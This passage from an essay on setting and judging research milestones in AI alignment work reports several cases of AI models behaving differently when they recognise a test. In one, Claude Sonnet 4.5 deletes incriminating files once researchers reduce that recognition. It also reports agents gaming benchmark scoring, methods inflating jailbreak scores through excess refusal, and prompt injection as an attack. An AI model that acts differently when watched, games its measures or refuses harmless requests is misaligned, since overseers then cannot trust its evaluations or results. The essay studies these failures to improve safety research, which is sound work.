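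> We missed the milestone, which required the investigator to find 12of the 20 goals with our tool and at least four more than with the baseline tools. It found 11 with our tool and 8 with the baseline tools. It also reported a goal in two ordinary models, which was within the limit. The judge found no fault in the test. Seven of our nine misses came from models trained by the same method, so we suspect that this method leaves no trace our tool can detect, but we formed that view after seeing the results. We now put the chance that the agenda would work at 11 per cent. All but one of us have moved to other projects. We are releasing the code, the test models and every answer the investigator gave.

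The sentence about the training method is labelled as an idea that came after the results, so that readers don't mistake it for a prediction the team had tested. The 11 per cent estimate helps the doctoral student, whose break-even point may differ because her time costs less or she has an idea the team didn't try.

### Small efforts and second chances

Keeping one person on a dropped agenda makes sense when the knowledge would be hard to rebuild and outside events may revive the idea. That person needs a different job from the old team's. Here, they could maintain the test, try other people's new methods on it, and look for a trace in models trained by the method that defeated the tool. If they spend the year improving the old tool instead, the team has continued the old agenda at a seventh of its size, with less chance of success and no new test.

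A team can also drop the work completely and write down what would make it start again. The best condition comes from the reason for stopping. Google DeepMind's condition for returning to research on sparse autoencoders was vague. The hidden-goals team can be more exact, because it stopped when it put the chance that the agenda works at 11 per cent, just below the break-even of 12. Even weak evidence in the agenda's favour would justify another look. If the tool had found only five goals, the chance would be 3 per cent, and the new evidence would have to be more than four times as likely if the agenda works as if it doesn't.

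The study of individual neurons, which many researchers left for methods such as sparse autoencoders, may be worth resuming. Cammarata, who helped pioneer the early work at OpenAI and then became pessimistic about it, recently went back to one of the original image models. A neuron in it had appeared to respond to both cars and cats, but he now argues that it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review coverage. If he is right about most such neurons, the field's reason for leaving them was partly mistaken.

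One reinterpreted neuron wouldn't be enough to justify returning, and the report quotes sharp criticism of the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Hilton thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models and that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture. But Goodfire, where Cammarata works, has also published measurements on language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises them, reporting that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, and that most neurons had a single recognisable function. It adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether this applies to those labs' unpublished designs.

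Researchers have no agreed way to judge whether these results are enough to justify returning, because nobody wrote down a condition when the field moved on. It could have been something like "return if at least half of a random sample of neurons in a language model each respond to one kind of context, as judged by people who didn't choose the sample". Someone would still have to check the condition, so a team that shelves an agenda can schedule a day once or twice a year for one person to compare recent papers with it and tell the former members only if the answer has changed.

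## How criteria distort research and how to notice

A criterion can mislead a team that follows it word for word. The method being tested might pass for a reason unrelated to the team's claim, or the team might learn to raise the score without getting closer to its goal. Comparing the result with the criterion as written won't reveal either problem.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model would misbehave when given a tempting opportunity, such as a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct shortly before an inspection. The model never misbehaved in 100 invented scenarios like this, but more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. A developer whose milestone was a misbehaviour rate below 1 per cent could still have declared success.

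Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on the model, reports that Lindsey's team tried several ways of weakening the internal activity associated with recognising a test. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8 to 9 per cent, and most versions gave 5 per cent or less. Equally large changes to random features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model isn't enough to explain the result.

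Google DeepMind summarised this as a rise from 0 to roughly 8 per cent, but the effect depended on the test:

| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with recognition reduced | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

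Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 was probably also real. It is clear for research sabotage, though with only 100 scenarios the gap between 9 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it could not tell that it was being tested. Recognising a test might also just remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive anyone.

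Even so, a pass is much weaker evidence when models can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its model is safe. A safe model would pass 95 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test would pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe to 90 per cent. But if 80 per cent of unsafe models recognise the test and pass as often as safe ones do, a pass raises it only to

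(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.78) ≈ 55 per cent.

The clearest warning sign is a model that comments on being tested, but a model may recognize a test without saying so. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well without mentioning a test, but deleted incriminating files once researchers had reduced its ability to recognize that it was being tested. A sudden jump to a perfect score is another reason to examine the result more closely.

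Developers can repeat the test after reducing the model's ability to recognise it as a test, but the intervention might also impair the model's reasoning or weaken something related to good conduct. More realistic scenarios would avoid that doubt but take more work to build. Test recognition is a growing problem. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

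### When the measure becomes the target

*Against Proxy*, a philosophy paper, states Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At first, many ways of raising a score also serve the goal, so the two often improve together. Once people have used those up, they are left with ways of raising the score alone. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss every careful liar.

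Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured this effect in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report on the AI researchers that tackled ten alignment failures. The AI researchers normally tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. In a separate run, they worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, not used to develop it, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

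A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave three teams of AI researchers one benchmark each. All three teams improved their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. One easy way to score well was to make the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95 per cent of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 43 per cent.

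Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends proxy tasks and warned about Goodhart's law from the start. It tells researchers to attack their own proxies regularly by asking how each could diverge from the real goal and what happens on different data, and to replace any proxy that stops tracking the goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the approach but asks "when, how, and by whom" proxies should be attacked. Amer thinks the advice leaves the approach's central problem unsolved, because researchers still need to know when a proxy has stopped working.

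*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that success on a proxy supports a larger conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for the success under which the real goal would not be met. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score didn't rule out that the model was recognising the test. The objection is correct about what a pass can establish, but a team deciding what to work on next year needs to rule out only the likely alternatives.

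Chen and colleagues' data suggest an answer to Amer's question. For two failures, they took methods from different points in the ranking and tested each with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to draw out bad behaviour from another in conversation. Nobody had used Petri to choose among these methods. Its scores range from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Bottom of the ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
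|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle made the models much safer, while moving from the middle to the top made little or no difference. Because there were so few methods, Chen and colleagues treat this as a question for further research. A team can still use the same comparison as a warning system, by keeping a second measure that nobody tries to improve and investigating when the two stop moving together. For the hidden-goals tool, a colleague could train five new models every quarter, using a different method each time, and report only how many goals the tool found. The check would lose its value if the team began using those scores to choose between versions of the tool.

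The harder people optimise for a measure, the sooner it fails. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation, higher scores can accompany worse outcomes, and that nobody can tell in advance when this will start. The paper's argument is about training general-purpose AI systems, which involves far more optimisation pressure than a small team with one test a year can apply. A measure can also remain useful after somebody has gamed it. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), AI agents designing models for other agents to interpret sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring, but scores on tests withheld from them still correlated strongly with performance on later tasks.

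### Changing the test without moving the goalposts

If teams are supposed to replace bad proxies, a team that is about to fail can always say that its proxy was bad. Google DeepMind expects a project's theory of change to stay mostly stable while researchers refine the goal and change the proxy. This helps, but a failing team will mostly be tempted to change the goal or the proxy, which it is still allowed to do.

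A project the DeepMind team supervised shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Two researchers wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without altering the examples. They kept that task throughout but tried several methods and datasets before they found a method that worked. This is a sensible way to explore, but if they had been trying to meet a milestone, each new dataset would have given them another chance to succeed by luck, and they would have needed to confirm the result on a dataset that someone else had chosen.

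A good way to check a proposed change is to ask whether the team would have made it after a pass. If the hidden-goals team discovers that several test models never learned their goals, it has a reason to replace those models whatever the score was. But if the team fails and then decides that the goals were too abstract, it should ask whether it would have thrown out a success for the same reason.

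A team that changes its test should write down the reason, keep the original deadline, and publish the old result next to the new one. In case the new test is easier, the team should also run the baseline and a deliberately useless version of its tool on it before trying the real one. These steps can double the work of testing, which is useful because it discourages teams from changing tests.

### Targets that are too easy

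People who expect to be judged by a target have a reason to set it low, but a target can also be too easy by accident. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities. One check tested how well the model followed instructions using only 200 prompts, so a method could lower the score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

The best method for each of the ten failures passed the check. Yet the instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but all ten together are hard to explain that way, although the cases are not fully independent because they share the same prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities were unchanged. But *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's shorter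 account of the same work, says the methods succeed "without degrading capabilities".

*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes the general problem that a result can genuinely pass its own test but become misleading when a summary turns it into a larger claim without adding evidence. When teams write a criterion, they can prevent some of this by also writing the sentence they will publish if it is met. For the instruction-following check, that sentence might have been "no method lowered the score by more than 13 points", which few readers would take to mean that the methods did no damage.

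A target is probably too easy if the baseline already meets it, or if everyone on the team privately expects to pass. Suppose a working agenda would pass 99 per cent of the time and a hopeless one 90 per cent of the time. A pass would raise the estimated chance that an agenda works from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent. The team could ask an outsider to set a harder target, but this risks stopping more agendas that work. If the problem is a noisy measurement, using four times as many prompts would roughly halve the damage that can go undetected, but each check would take about four times as long.

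Low pass marks can still work well as kill criteria, as the hidden-goals team's calculation showed. The only mistake would be to present a bare pass as a success.

### What nobody measures

Work that produces a score tends to displace work that doesn't, even if nobody intends it. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Ngo suggests that this happened to AI as a whole: researchers in the early decades were trying to understand thought, but as deep learning rose, the field set that goal aside for results that were easier to measure. He admits that it is easy to fit a theory like this to the past. Deep learning also produced systems that work, so even if he is right about what the field gave up, the change may have been worthwhile.

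Alignment research could go the same way because automated researchers are cheap and need something to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. These failures could be dangerous in more capable models, but an automated researcher has no score to improve. Scores can also undervalue interpretability. If two methods reduce deception equally but only one explains why the model was deceptive, a criterion based on the deception score ignores the explanation, and researchers may choose the other method because it costs less.

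To check for this, a team can write down how many weeks people spent on each step of its theory of change in the last quarter. The hidden-goals team has a score for finding goals but none for whether a developer would act on what the tool finds, so it could easily spend a year improving the score without ever talking to a developer. It might reserve a fifth of its time for steps that have no measure and ask an outsider to read a short account of the results. Nobody will be able to say exactly whether that time was well spent, and some weak work will probably continue.

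### One test for a whole field

A shared test makes agendas easy to compare, but a flaw in it affects all of them. Suppose a field has three agendas that would succeed. If each has its own test, with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly stopping it, the chance of losing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If all three take the same test, and it has a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that fails every working method, the chance is 20 per cent. The field loses 0.6 good agendas on average in both cases, but the shared test makes it 25 times as likely to lose all three.

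Several of Anthropic's safety reports had used scenarios that tempted a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it left out the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was in a test. The suite's many prompts were all variants of three basic scenarios, so Anthropic no longer trusted any of them. Results from a test with this kind of flaw should be treated as void, however good the score.

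A flawed benchmark can also inflate the results of every method at once. Interpretability researchers often test their tools on models trained narrowly to show one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models and found that the training left strong traces in their internal activity, even on unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these traces was much better at identifying the purpose of the training than agents without access to the model's internals. Training on more varied data would probably leave weaker traces, so a tool that does well on these models may fail on real ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise warns that such benchmarks seem to overstate how well interpretability methods work. If many agendas rely on them, the field will continue some work that it should stop, and a better benchmark could then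 make all of those agendas look bad at once.

One warning sign is that nobody has checked how closely the test models resemble ordinary ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should reliably show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and internal activity. According to that paper, Marks's auditing game and *The Model Organism Lottery* reported only how often the models showed the behaviour.

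Mixing unrelated material into the training data should weaken the traces, but too much may weaken the behaviour as well. A field could also use a common test to compare agendas and require a second test, built by different people, before stopping any of them. This would be more expensive, and nobody could compare the second set of results directly.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can try far more ways of raising a score than people can, and people have less time to check each attempt. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could therefore be convincing but badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They are mainly concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge poorly. People are good at judging whether a picture contains a bus, even though the standard is hard to define exactly, but they are much worse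 at judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks people judge poorly, so an AI system's advice about which agendas to stop would be especially hard to check.

When developers train AI researchers to produce work people approve of, they remove the errors people notice and may leave the others. Suppose 100 papers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 82 errors and miss 18. If training then removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers find about 9 and miss about 10. Errors found fall by 89 per cent but errors missed fall by only 45 per cent, so a milestone based on errors found would overstate the improvement. Bowkis and colleagues expect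 further trouble when AI systems also design the measures, because a flaw in a measure spreads to all the later research that tries to score well on it.

Chen and colleagues, whose report came out three months later, chose problems that avoid some of these difficulties. Public benchmarks already existed for failures such as deception and jailbreaks, so they could use a score to judge whether a method worked. The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and before seeing a method's result they had to describe the method in a document that nobody could change afterward. The gains carried over to the hidden benchmark, and the methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models. The trained models scored as safer on Petri in almost every comparison.

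This is good evidence that AI systems can meet milestones that require reducing a measured failure and confirming the gain on a hidden test. It doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, because people still made the difficult judgements, deciding which benchmarks represented each failure after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Claude models did the research, checked the code and ran the audits, so they might all have missed the same problems.

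In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, close to the released version's 72 per cent. But this time Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. A milestone for this kind of work would need another test.

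Labs can also test the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. Before relying on automated research to decide which agendas to stop, a lab could require the second team to catch at least 45 of 50 hidden errors. This would take a lot of expert time, and the errors people think of planting may not resemble the ones AI systems make on their own. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI researcher that reveals a test to the model by putting the word "scheming" in a file name, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A lab could therefore record the real mistakes it finds in automated research and include them in the next round.
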